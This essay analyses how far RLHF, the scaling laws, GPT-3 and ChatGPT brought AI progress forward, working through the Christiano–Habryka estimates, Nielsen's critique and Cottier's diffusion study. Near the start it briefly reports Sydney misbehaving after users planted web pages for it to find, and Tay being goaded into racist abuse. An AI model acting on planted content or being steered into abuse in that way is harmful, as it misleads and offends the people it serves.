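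Other commenters pointed out differences unrelated to RLHF. Sydney could search the web, and users deliberately planted pages for it to find. It also repeated itself in a way that 002 did not. Neither did LaMDA, a Google chatbot from early 2022 that also had no RLHF. The commenter who noticed this accepted Gwern's view that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Microsoft kept the product running, and its immediate remedy was to limit conversations to five turns, since the worst behaviour came in long ones. This is the sort of "hacky" fix that Christiano had said could replace much of RLHF.

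Sydney does support a narrower version of Habryka's claim. One commenter guessed that RLHF only modestly improves a chatbot's good answers but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. Tests on ordinary questions wouldn't show that second effect, yet large companies decide whether to release a product largely based on its worst behaviour. Google had LaMDA working long before ChatGPT and kept it from the general public, partly out of concern for its reputation. For such a company, fewer terrible answers could matter more than slightly better good ones.

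### What later training practice shows

Later methods suggest that OpenAI's version of RLHF was fairly easy to replace. In May 2023 researchers at Meta and several universities published LIMA, a model trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Raters found its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. The same month, a group at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's rankings without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta used it for Llama 3.1, one of the leading open models of 2024.

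Developers have found it much harder to do without learning from ratings in some form. Meta's researchers reported that many of them preferred supervised training when they began work on Llama 2, but changed their minds when reinforcement learning proved highly effective for its cost. Anthropic replaced many of the human ratings with ratings by an AI, but kept the reinforcement learning. Developers of leading chatbots have generally not gone back to imitation alone, though they might have if it worked nearly as well.

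Hindsight also makes the substitutes look easier to develop than they would have been without RLHF. The Stanford group derived its method from the mathematics of RLHF, and by 2023 people knew from ChatGPT what a good assistant was like. Work done before then without the safety team's help is a better guide, and LaMDA is the best example. Google's engineers had people rate its answers, trained the model to predict those ratings, and used the predictions to discard unsafe answers and choose the best of the rest. This takes more computing power for each reply, but it gets much of the benefit of a reward model, and OpenAI's rivals had it running by early 2022.

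Companies would also have needed reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer, as OpenAI, DeepSeek and others did from 2024. Once a laboratory can do this, applying the same methods to human ratings is a small step. RLHF therefore probably arrived no more than a few years earlier than it otherwise would have, and companies could have used cruder methods for part of that time. Christiano said much the same to Patel in a 2023 podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He had expected RLHF to happen at some point, so his work "was mostly a case of acceleration".

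Christiano could have brought RLHF forward by two years while bringing AGI forward by a few days. But the same reasoning limits the good he did. One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did neither good nor harm. Christiano answered that in most of science, the main effect of any work is to make things happen sooner. He also conceded that the more advanced safety methods he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers gained less from the early start than he had planned.

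### Would others have done it?

In February 2023, Conjecture criticized the replaceability argument. It accepted that someone might eventually have developed RLHF or something similar, but rejected the assumption that people quickly adopt useful ideas. It argued that markets become efficient only when informed people compete hard, and that before ChatGPT there were few cutting-edge researchers and little commercial pressure on them. According to Habryka, Christiano had once relied on this assumption, arguing that if RLHF were holding back sales, more people who wanted to sell AI would be working on it.

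Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a better answer by having the model write out its reasoning first. People around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, discovered the trick, and Conjecture wrote that it took a few years to spread. A few years is somewhat too long, because the game began using GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and Google researchers published a well-known paper on the technique in January 2022. Still, rich companies apparently took about eighteen months to use a trick that costs nothing. A commenter on the essay replied that laboratories had often discussed the idea and that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit, so the delay had almost no effect on timelines.

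The same may be true of RLHF, which is of little use on a model too weak to give good answers. If so, the long neglect that Habryka and Conjecture noticed was partly due to the lack of a model as good as GPT-3.5. Their argument is good evidence that nobody else would have developed RLHF for language models in 2019, but weaker evidence about 2022, when language models were nearly good enough to sell.

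Conjecture also warned that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher excused them in this way. They would add up, but only to A × B. Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, argued in the discussion that saying others would have done the work means saying its harm is small, and that nobody could use that as a reason to advance AI for its own sake.

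### Nielsen's claim about alignment research in general

Michael Nielsen extends the argument from RLHF to practical alignment work in general. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) calls such work "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers and investors and more acceptable to governments. He compares it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He admires Christiano's essay but thinks it only partly addressed how much RLHF would hasten dangerous AI.

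As evidence, Nielsen cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its release in 2016, after users had got it to post racist abuse. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he writes, AI would still be getting minor mentions on page 19 of The New York Times. But Tay was a much weaker system, and without RLHF OpenAI would more likely have released something like text-davinci-002 in a chat window. When Sydney, a more recent chatbot, behaved badly, The New York Times put it on the front page, though ChatGPT had already made chatbots news by then.

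Nielsen (2025) restated the claim in April 2025 in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to anyone who has it, whether or not it obeys them, and that alignment does little to reduce this danger while making the technology easier to sell. In a postscript that June, he gave RLHF as an example and predicted that each new alignment technique would likewise keep stronger systems acceptable to society. Neither essay gives a figure for the resulting speed-up.

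Christiano accepts much of this. He told Patel that getting AI to do what people want is part of the "basket" of things that make it usable, so alignment work contributes to every other harm AI may do. If alignment were bad enough, he said, people would not build AI systems at all. But he thinks withholding alignment is among the most damaging ways to slow AI down, and that anyone who wants a slowdown should first target other parts of the basket, such as computing power. In his 2023 post he compared withholding alignment to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. He expects alignment work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover significantly before it speeds AI up by as much as a year.

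Nielsen's advice to researchers is also hard to reconcile with his claim that alignment work speeds up AI. He says that companies will always pay for alignment because it helps them sell products, and that people who care about safety should therefore do work the market neglects. If that is right, one more alignment researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic is easy to replace and hardly speeds up AI. The two views are easier to reconcile for 2017, when almost nobody was paying for alignment and a few people could make a technique arrive years earlier. But Nielsen also applies his criticism to the present, writing that many of those working on alignment at the two companies have probably made human extinction, or something equally bad, more likely.

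Christiano told Habryka that the strongest case against safety researchers concerned their role in training large language models, not their work on RLHF.

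## Turning ChatGPT's effect on investment into weeks

In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Habryka also argued about the money that ChatGPT drew into AI. This seems to be the only public exchange in which anyone has converted dollars of AI investment into time.

### Ten billion dollars

Habryka's best guess was that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, on top of whatever GPT-3 had already caused. He thought it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised the valuation by $10 billion, let alone raised investment in OpenAI by that much. Habryka replied that he had meant investment across the whole industry, and that he expected most of it to come from Google's internal budget and companies other than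 OpenAI.

He justified the figure by noting that ChatGPT had about as many users as other products worth $10 billion and was growing much faster than nearly all of them. When the bank UBS estimated in February 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, a commenter who was apparently Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half, which would make it $15 billion.

But a product's value is different from the amount of investment it causes. A chatbot could be worth $10 billion to its owner because it takes customers from a search engine, without anyone investing more in AI. It could also cause far more investment than it is worth if it frightens a rival with a large budget into spending more.

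Christiano's main objection was that people were going to find out how good language models had become anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. Christiano therefore wanted to ask how much spending ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. If Google spends $10 billion in January instead of May, that speeds up AI much less than if it would otherwise never have spent the money.

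### How much one product can explain

Christiano also thought that Habryka's method would assign far too much credit in total. AI investment depended on the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, how well transformers worked, Google's decision not to scale up language models aggressively, and many other factors. Christiano argued that if each of these had an effect as large as the one Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, together they would explain "100000%" of the variation in AI investment.

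Habryka tried to justify his $10 billion figure by comparing it with total AI investment. He guessed that this total was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, that it varies by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depends on which products take off. By these guesses, products account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. This share seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years. He wouldn't have found 40% crazy either, because the biggest product often has a much larger effect than the others.

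Christiano then corrected his own objection, in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes have to add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't have to add up to anything in particular. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, and a hundred independent causes each push it up or down by $10 billion. In billions of dollars:

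100 × 10² = 10,000 = 100²

The hundred causes explain all of the variance, although their effects would total $1,000 billion if simply added. In any given year, some raise investment and others lower it, so they largely cancel out.

Habryka admitted that he had been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly too. If his 50% is a standard deviation, then on a total of $200 billion the standard deviation is $100 billion. The variance is 100², or 10,000, and products account for 5,000 of it. A $10 billion effect contributes 10², or 100, which is 2% of the products' part. On a total of $500 billion, it is only 0.3%. Habryka had believed that ChatGPT needed to explain 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, but it needed to explain at most 2%. An effect that explained 20% on the smaller total would be about $32 billion, and one that explained 8% on the larger total would be about $50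 billion.

So $10 billion is small enough to be possible, but this calculation doesn't show that it is correct. The rule also holds only for independent causes, and ChatGPT could not have existed without OpenAI or the transformer.

### From a percentage to a few weeks

Much of the disagreement disappeared once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Habryka's total included about $100 billion for start-ups and other new organisations, and $100 billion to $400 billion spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. An extra $10 billion would raise that total by 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he was probably happy to agree to.

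He guessed that such a rise could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He also thought ChatGPT had sped up AI in other ways. He estimated that its release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks in total, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

Christiano didn't show how he converted percentages into weeks. He did list what the answer depends on, including how fast investment is growing, how much of that growth leads to further growth, and how quickly extra money stops being useful.

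A simple model can check whether his guess is reasonable. It is only an illustration, and neither man used it. Suppose AI investment starts at S₀ and grows by a factor G every year, so that after t years it is S₀Gᵗ. Then something raises it permanently by a share x. The new path is the same as the old one moved earlier by some number of years, δ:

(1 + x) × S₀Gᵗ = S₀G^(t+δ)

δ = ln(1 + x) / ln(G)

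If investment doubles every year, G is 2. A 2% rise in investment then brings spending forward by 0.0198 / 0.693 = 0.029 years, or about 10 days, and a 5% rise brings it forward by about 26 days. AI progress also depends on researchers' ideas, which don't come proportionally faster with more money. If investment drives half of progress, AGI comes 5 to 13 days sooner, which is close to Christiano's one to two weeks.

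The agreement shows that his guess follows from fairly ordinary assumptions, though other assumptions would give a different answer. If investment grows by only 30% a year, the same rises bring spending forward by 28 to 68 days, because spending would otherwise take longer to reach the higher level. The actual rate was probably between the two. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that capital spending by the largest technology companies has grown by about 70% a year since GPT-4. At that rate, the rises bring spending forward by 14 to 34 days.

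One could also measure growth in computing power instead of dollars, since chips improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If 5% more money buys 5% more computing power, the lead is 8 to 19 days.

### A rise that lasts only one year

The formula assumes that the extra share is permanent. To stay 5% above a path that doubles every year, investors have to add $10 billion in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $40 billion in the third. If ChatGPT instead caused a single burst of spending and investment then returned to its old path, much less of the lead would remain.

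Suppose that progress depends on the total amount ever invested in AI, and that annual investment doubles every year. If investors spend 5% more than they otherwise would have for one year, the total at the end of that year is 2.5% higher, a lead of about 13 days. Two years later, the extra money makes up only 0.6% of a much larger total, and the lead has shrunk to about three days. After five years it is less than half a day. This catch-up explains why Christiano cut his estimate for a one-year rise to under a week.

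ChatGPT's effect on investment was probably somewhere between a burst and a permanent rise. A company that builds a large AI team in a panic usually keeps most of it, and the team asks for a bigger budget the next year. But the company might have built the same team six months later anyway, in which case ChatGPT caused only the first six months of the team's spending.

### Money that aims at AGI

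Habryka accepted the method but thought the $10 billion would do unusual damage, because much of it would go directly to AGI research. He guessed it counted three to five times as much as other money in AI. He had long assumed that a dollar spent on applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, though he called this a random guess with huge uncertainty.

In the model, tripling a rise of 2% to 5% makes it 6% to 15%, and multiplying it by five makes it 10% to 25%. The table shows how many days early spending comes for the smallest and largest of these rises and for Christiano's original ones.

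| Yearly growth in investment | 2% rise | 5% rise | 6% rise (2% × 3) | 25% rise (5% × 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 days | 26 days | 31 days | 118 days |
| 70% | 14 days | 34 days | 40 days | 153 days |
| 30% | 28 days | 68 days | 81 days | 310 days |

All of these figures halve if investment drives only half of progress. With yearly doubling, Habryka's multiplier then gives about two to eight weeks. His own total was 8 to 16 weeks, which he didn't think was enormously far from Christiano's figure.

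He had other reasons for a higher estimate. He saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and a 5% chance of a one-year speed-up would add more than two and a half weeks to the average. He also expected extra investment to attract still more, and he worried about the number of companies trying to build AGI, which he thought would make AI harder to regulate. Someone replied that large companies like Microsoft and Google often welcome regulation because they can afford it better than their smaller competitors can, so it might even slow AI down.

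Habryka's multiplier of three to five is probably too high, even if his ten-to-one ratio is right. If a share s of all AI spending goes to AGI research, and a dollar there does ten times as much as a dollar elsewhere, then a dollar of AGI research does 10 / (1 + 9s) times as much as the average dollar. For the multiplier to be between three and five, s would have to be between 11% and 26%, and all the money that ChatGPT attracted would have to go to AGI research.

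There is some evidence about s, though for a later date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five best-equipped developers of frontier AI had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If 45% of spending went to AGI research, the multiplier would be about two. But s could have been well below 45% in 2023, because these developers also use much of their computing power to serve customers, and OpenAI's share, at least, had been smaller a year earlier. The stronger objection is that some of the investment ChatGPT prompted went to the kind of application that Habryka thinks does little for AGI, such as the chatbots Microsoft and Google put into search engines and office software.

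Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. They calculated that if four big companies had each invested $50 billion in AI in 2023, each could have employed about 55,000 people on it, when each had only around 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. They guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20% rise, which brings spending forward by 96 days if it doubles every year. But anyone who uses this smaller total should leave out Habryka's multiplier, because counting only the investment that matters for AGI makes the same adjustment as multiplying the money aimed at AGI.

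### What investment did from 2023 to 2026

Habryka and Christiano were guessing at the start of 2023, but most of the figures they needed now exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the money that flowed into AI companies through private investment, acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings, but leaves out what companies like Google spend internally. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the capital spending of the companies that run the largest data centres. This covers part of what's missing, but also includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI.

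| Year | Corporate investment in AI companies | Capital spending by the largest data-centre companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $361 billion | $131 billion |
| 2022 | $253 billion | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $201 billion | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $253 billion | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $582 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | no figure yet | $777 billion (expected) |

Some of Habryka's guesses were close. He guessed about $100 billion of investment in start-ups and new organisations, and Stanford HAI counted $104 billion of private investment in AI companies in 2023. He was also right that investment varies hugely from year to year.

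In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, both totals fell. Habryka could still be right, because an extra $10 billion would be easy to miss in a total that fell by $52 billion. Without ChatGPT, it might have fallen by $62 billion. The totals also don't show that companies changed what they were buying. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so the data-centre companies moved money to AI chips well before they increased their budgets.

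The large increases came later and are continuing. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. Chittum (2026) noted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon kept its plan to spend about $220 billion even though its free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion.

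Many people date the boom in AI investment from ChatGPT. Epoch AI writes that OpenAI "kicked off the AI boom" with it, and an analyst quoted by CIO Dive said that capital spending had ballooned since its launch. From 2020 to 2022, the data-centre companies' capital spending grew from $97 billion to $159 billion, or about 28% a year. At that rate, it would have reached about $427 billion in 2026, and $777 billion nearly two and a half years later. Someone who credited the whole difference to ChatGPT would conclude that it brought this spending forward by nearly two and a half years, whereas Christiano's estimate of how much sooner AGI would arrive was a few weeks.

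That conclusion would be wrong, because most of the increase came after later products that also attracted money. GPT-4 followed ChatGPT so closely that a graph of yearly spending can't separate their effects. Later models earned far more than the first ChatGPT did. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, largely because companies were paying for AI that writes code. Investors would have wanted to fund such a business whether or not they had heard of ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT deserves some credit for these later models, since it helped raise the money that paid for them, but it shares that credit with everything else that made them good.

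A given rise in spending also buys less progress than it does in the model when chips and data centres are scarce, because some of the extra money only raises their price. Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted in the third quarter of 2026, partly because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply.

GPT-4's release date is a better check on the estimates than the size of the boom. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have drawn investors' attention anyway, ChatGPT started the boom at most 104 days, or about 15 weeks, early. His estimate of one to four weeks then means that AGI will arrive sooner by 7% to 27% of that head start. Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks is more than half of the head start, and the top of his range is slightly longer than all of it.

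How much of the head start lasts depends on what investors were reacting to. If they fund AI according to how good the best available product is, GPT-4 alone would have brought them to the same level of spending, and little of the head start would last. If they need a fixed time to build data centres and hire people after they first become interested, most of it could last. Habryka could also be right if, without ChatGPT, OpenAI had sold GPT-4 mainly to software developers, as it had sold GPT-3, and the public had gone on ignoring language models for another year. But GPT-4 was so much better than its predecessors that this seems unlikely, and a figure near Christiano's four weeks is easier to defend than one near Habryka's sixteen.

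### Altman's worry about the launch

In December 2023, Altman said that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had thought ChatGPT would be only a "medium deal" (Fortune, 2023). If OpenAI underestimated how people would react to its own model, rivals had even less reason to plan for that reaction, which makes it more believable that ChatGPT changed their plans.

Altman had sounded more troubled that June. At an event held by The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, he said he lost the most sleep over the hypothetical that "we already have done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". In his next sentence, which Shin (2023) quoted in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, he worried that there was "something hard and complicated in there" that OpenAI hadn't understood and had now set in motion. Without that sentence, people could easily take his remark for an admission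 that he had sped up AI too much.

He may have meant the race between companies or, at least as plausibly, an unknown danger in the technology. Only four months earlier he had said that short timelines were probably for the best, so he would not have considered an earlier AGI "something really bad" in itself. Fortune (2025) reported that by September 2025 he was losing sleep over small decisions about how ChatGPT behaves, because each of them affects hundreds of millions of people.

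### How much of ChatGPT is due to safety advocates

Every figure in the exchange is for the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. To estimate how much safety advocates sped up AI, one would also need to know how much of that effect they were responsible for, and nobody knows this.

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. That share comes to at least four to eight weeks using his estimate of ChatGPT's total effect, and between half a week and two weeks using Christiano's. Christiano would not accept that RLHF accounted for half of the impact. Even if it did, the safety researchers' own share is smaller, because RLHF was fairly easy to replace.

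The share could also be much larger. If OpenAI would not have existed without safety advocates, they are responsible for all of ChatGPT, regardless of who trained it or how. But then they are also responsible for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be only a small part of the speed-up they caused. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

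## Ben Cottier's study of how far GPT-3 sped up its rivals

GPT-3 is the only model in this story whose effect on other laboratories has been studied at length. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, published Ben Cottier's study, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, in the winter of 2022–23. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 led DeepMind and Google to scale up their language models six months sooner than they otherwise would have, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

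Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. By comparison, Christiano put his estimate for RLHF in a footnote, and Habryka worked out his for ChatGPT in a comment thread. But Cottier was estimating GPT-3's effect on its rivals, which is relevant to safety advocates only to the extent that they were responsible for GPT-3.

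### Nine models and what they cost

Cottier studied how models, code, data and ideas spread from one AI developer to others. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text piece by piece, uses all its parameters for each piece, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. He made detailed case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and recorded when the developers finished each one, what it cost, how many people worked on it and what they published about it. Two of the nine took less computing power to train than his definition requires, including GPT-NeoX-20B from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that had set out to replicate GPT-3.

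DeepMind was the first to outperform GPT-3, with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that it finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Outside researchers could not download a model about as good as GPT-3 until 23 months after the paper, when Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2020 | May 2022 |
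| Cost of the final training run (90% interval) | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Cost of all computing, including trials (90% interval) | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The 23-month figure is probably too short. Meta's OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which barely met Cottier's standard for "equally good". Readers told him that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse. He accepted this in January 2023 and said he would probably no longer count OPT-175B as a successful replication.

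For most developers, the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of engineers who knew how to train a model across hundreds of chips. DeepMind and Google had plenty of computing power and engineers. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful, and that making language models larger would improve them so predictably. They could learn this from OpenAI's results without seeing its code.

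OpenAI's training code for GPT-3 would have helped smaller groups more than larger ones. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published it, EleutherAI would have finished its model two months earlier (90% interval one to six months) and Meta two weeks earlier (one to six weeks). EleutherAI's mostly part-time contributors had worked on their own code for over a year, while Meta's logbook for its whole project covers about 11 weeks. Cottier was 90% confident that code released a year or more after a model speeds up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they already have their own.

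These smaller figures are rough too. OpenAI did publish GPT-3's settings, such as how much to adjust the model at each training step, and EleutherAI copied them. Cottier estimated the time saved at two weeks in one part of the study and at a month in another.

### Why seven months is not the speed-up

A reader told Cottier that how long rivals took to build their models was less interesting than how much GPT-3 had sped them up. The two can be very different. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. If it would have finished in June 2021 without knowing about GPT-3, then GPT-3 sped up Gopher by six months, but if it would have finished in December 2020 anyway, GPT-3 didn't speed it up at all.

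A short gap between GPT-3 and a rival's model may mean that GPT-3 sped the rival up only a little. DeepMind was quick partly because it had begun scaling up language models before it knew about GPT-3. Google paid less attention to scaling and took about 18 months to finish PaLM, its first model that was clearly better than GPT-3. GPT-3 may therefore have sped up Google more than DeepMind, although Cottier estimated six months for both.

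The length of the gap also depends on whether one compares when the models were trained or when they were published. Cottier guessed that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and waited seven months to publish it. If so, DeepMind finished training Gopher 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3. DeepMind then waited a year to publish, so its paper on Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, appeared about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper.

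### What the six months rests on

Cottier began by asking how surprising GPT-3 was. He estimated when experts would have expected a model that took as much computing power to train, using three methods:

- Trends in the computing power behind the average AI model put it 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication. He gave this 30% of the weight.
- A trend adjusted for the fact that the largest models are often ten times above average put it two months after. He gave this 50%.
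- A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. He gave this 20%.

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

Cottier therefore estimated that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The result depends heavily on whether one compares GPT-3 with average models or with the largest ones. One of the trends behind the 25-month figure covers language models alone and puts GPT-3 17 months early. The two-month figure uses the same trend but allows for a model with ten times the average computing power. Computing power for language models was growing tenfold every 15 months, so this allowance takes 15 months off the 17. Cottier gave the comparison with large models the most weight because he thought it was closer to what he wanted to know.

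Cottier then used his judgement to lower the estimate from 11 months to six. The trends didn't fully capture how much interest had grown at the top laboratories since 2018, when Google published BERT, an influential language model. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, also told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Two other pieces of evidence supported a higher figure. One was the safety researcher's "about a year", which Cottier had already used once. The other was a comment from Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind.

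Cottier widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning in 2020. Someone who had seen those plans could probably improve on his estimate quickly. He also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3, it would have taken six months, with the same interval, for anyone else to discover the laws or build a model as capable. This is the same guess applied to a second question, so it doesn't confirm the first estimate.

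Cottier warned that many of his main conclusions rested on arguments and intuition, without much hard evidence, and that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field. His study is still more useful than the other estimates because he showed each step, so readers can change the ones they disagree with.

### How a safety team came to scale language models

How much of the six months can be attributed to safety advocates depends on their role in GPT-3, which was large. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* credits several of the company's later founders with developing the scaling laws in 2019, while they were at OpenAI, and says the same team led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results".

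Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and others published the laws in January 2020. They had trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When they increased the model's size and its data along with the computing power, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which cuts it by 11%. A developer can therefore train some cheap models, draw the curve, and predict the loss of a model that would cost millions, though not exactly what that model will be able to do.

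Amodei's team had safety reasons for doing this. In a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei said that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah added that the safety team had worked on scaling because it thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously.

Amodei had told the journalist Karen Hao much the same in 2019, before the AI boom. He said he wanted a language model that people could give feedback to and talk with meaningfully about human values. The date matters because founders of an AI company might well remember their motives as nobler than they were.

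Hao also describes a more competitive motive. OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could be dangerous, and a larger model might be worse. Amodei therefore argued that OpenAI should make GPT-3 as big as possible, as fast as possible, but delay its release, to give itself a lead over less careful developers and time to make the model safe.

*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book *Empire of AI*, lists scaling laws, code generation and RLHF among the things that "had begun as AI safety projects" and later made OpenAI a commercial success. Many who worried about catastrophe came to feel that Altman had co-opted their work. Hao is probably right about where the projects began, but their origin doesn't show how soon somebody else would have begun them.

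Several people at OpenAI besides Amodei wanted a huge model. According to Hao, Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT, was already working on larger versions. With these leaders and ten thousand new chips on the way from Microsoft, OpenAI would surely have trained something bigger than GPT-2 even without Amodei's team. But it would have lacked the people who had worked out the curve and led the project, and the many researchers who preferred to scale up gradually might have got their way.

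### Who else was ready

Few people elsewhere shared the team's confidence. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that he and his colleagues were "among the first believers" in the idea that adding computing power would keep improving the models almost indefinitely. Even after OpenAI published GPT-3, many researchers were unimpressed. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls "much scoffing" at the waste of training a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests. Half a year later, the GPT-3 paper had won a best paper award, and researchers were claiming to have predicted it all along.

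Google was closer to GPT-3's scale than this suggests. In January 2020 it published Meena, a chatbot trained with about a third of GPT-3's computing power. Google had trained Meena before OpenAI published the scaling laws. This counts against henryaj's claim that there would have been "no appetite" for expensive training runs without them, at least for runs of GPT-3's size, which cost around $12 million, not hundreds of millions. Turc told Cottier that somebody else would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale. She thought Google had the resources to do it before OpenAI did but couldn't say when it would have become a priority.

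EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* listed six large language models to show that many well-funded developers were acquiring the technology: Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG, Switch Transformer, PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and Wudao 2.0. Only Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG came out before GPT-3, and the larger of them had a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. The other four appeared in 2021, after everyone in the field had seen GPT-3. They are better evidence that GPT-3 was easy to imitate than that someone else was about to build it.

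Hao concluded that no other company or investor, including Google and DeepMind, put unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for. The critic who called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" draws on Hao's book and guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

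That is several times longer than Cottier's six months, but Cottier was estimating when rivals would have trained a model like GPT-3, while the critic was estimating when somebody would have turned one into a popular product. By the end of 2021, Naver in South Korea, Baidu and Inspur in China, AI21 Labs in Israel, Microsoft with Nvidia, and Google had all trained models with more parameters than GPT-3. Training PaLM took about eight times as much computing power as training GPT-3. Hao is right that companies limited their spending before ChatGPT, but several still spent enough to overtake GPT-3.

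DeepMind had the best chance of building a model like GPT-3 independently, but it was following a safety advocate's advice when it scaled up its language models. Irving, a former colleague of Amodei's team, left OpenAI's safety team for DeepMind in October 2019. Soon afterwards he circulated a memo he had brought with him, which argued for scaling up language models. He told Cottier that DeepMind began doing so to use the models in alignment research.

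### People who held back

Some people tried not to speed AI up. Connor Leahy, who co-founded EleutherAI and later led Conjecture, said in an interview that EleutherAI had discovered at least two advances in AI capabilities "ahead of anyone else in the world" and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which the group published later.

If Conjecture is right that people around the game AI Dungeon had also discovered the trick, keeping it secret can't have gained much time. Leahy didn't name the other advance, so nobody can judge what keeping that one secret achieved. EleutherAI also tried to build a copy of GPT-3 that anyone could download, but it failed, mainly because it couldn't get enough chips. Leahy defended the models it did release by arguing that 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done as soon as OpenAI published the paper, because every major laboratory then knew such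 a model was possible.

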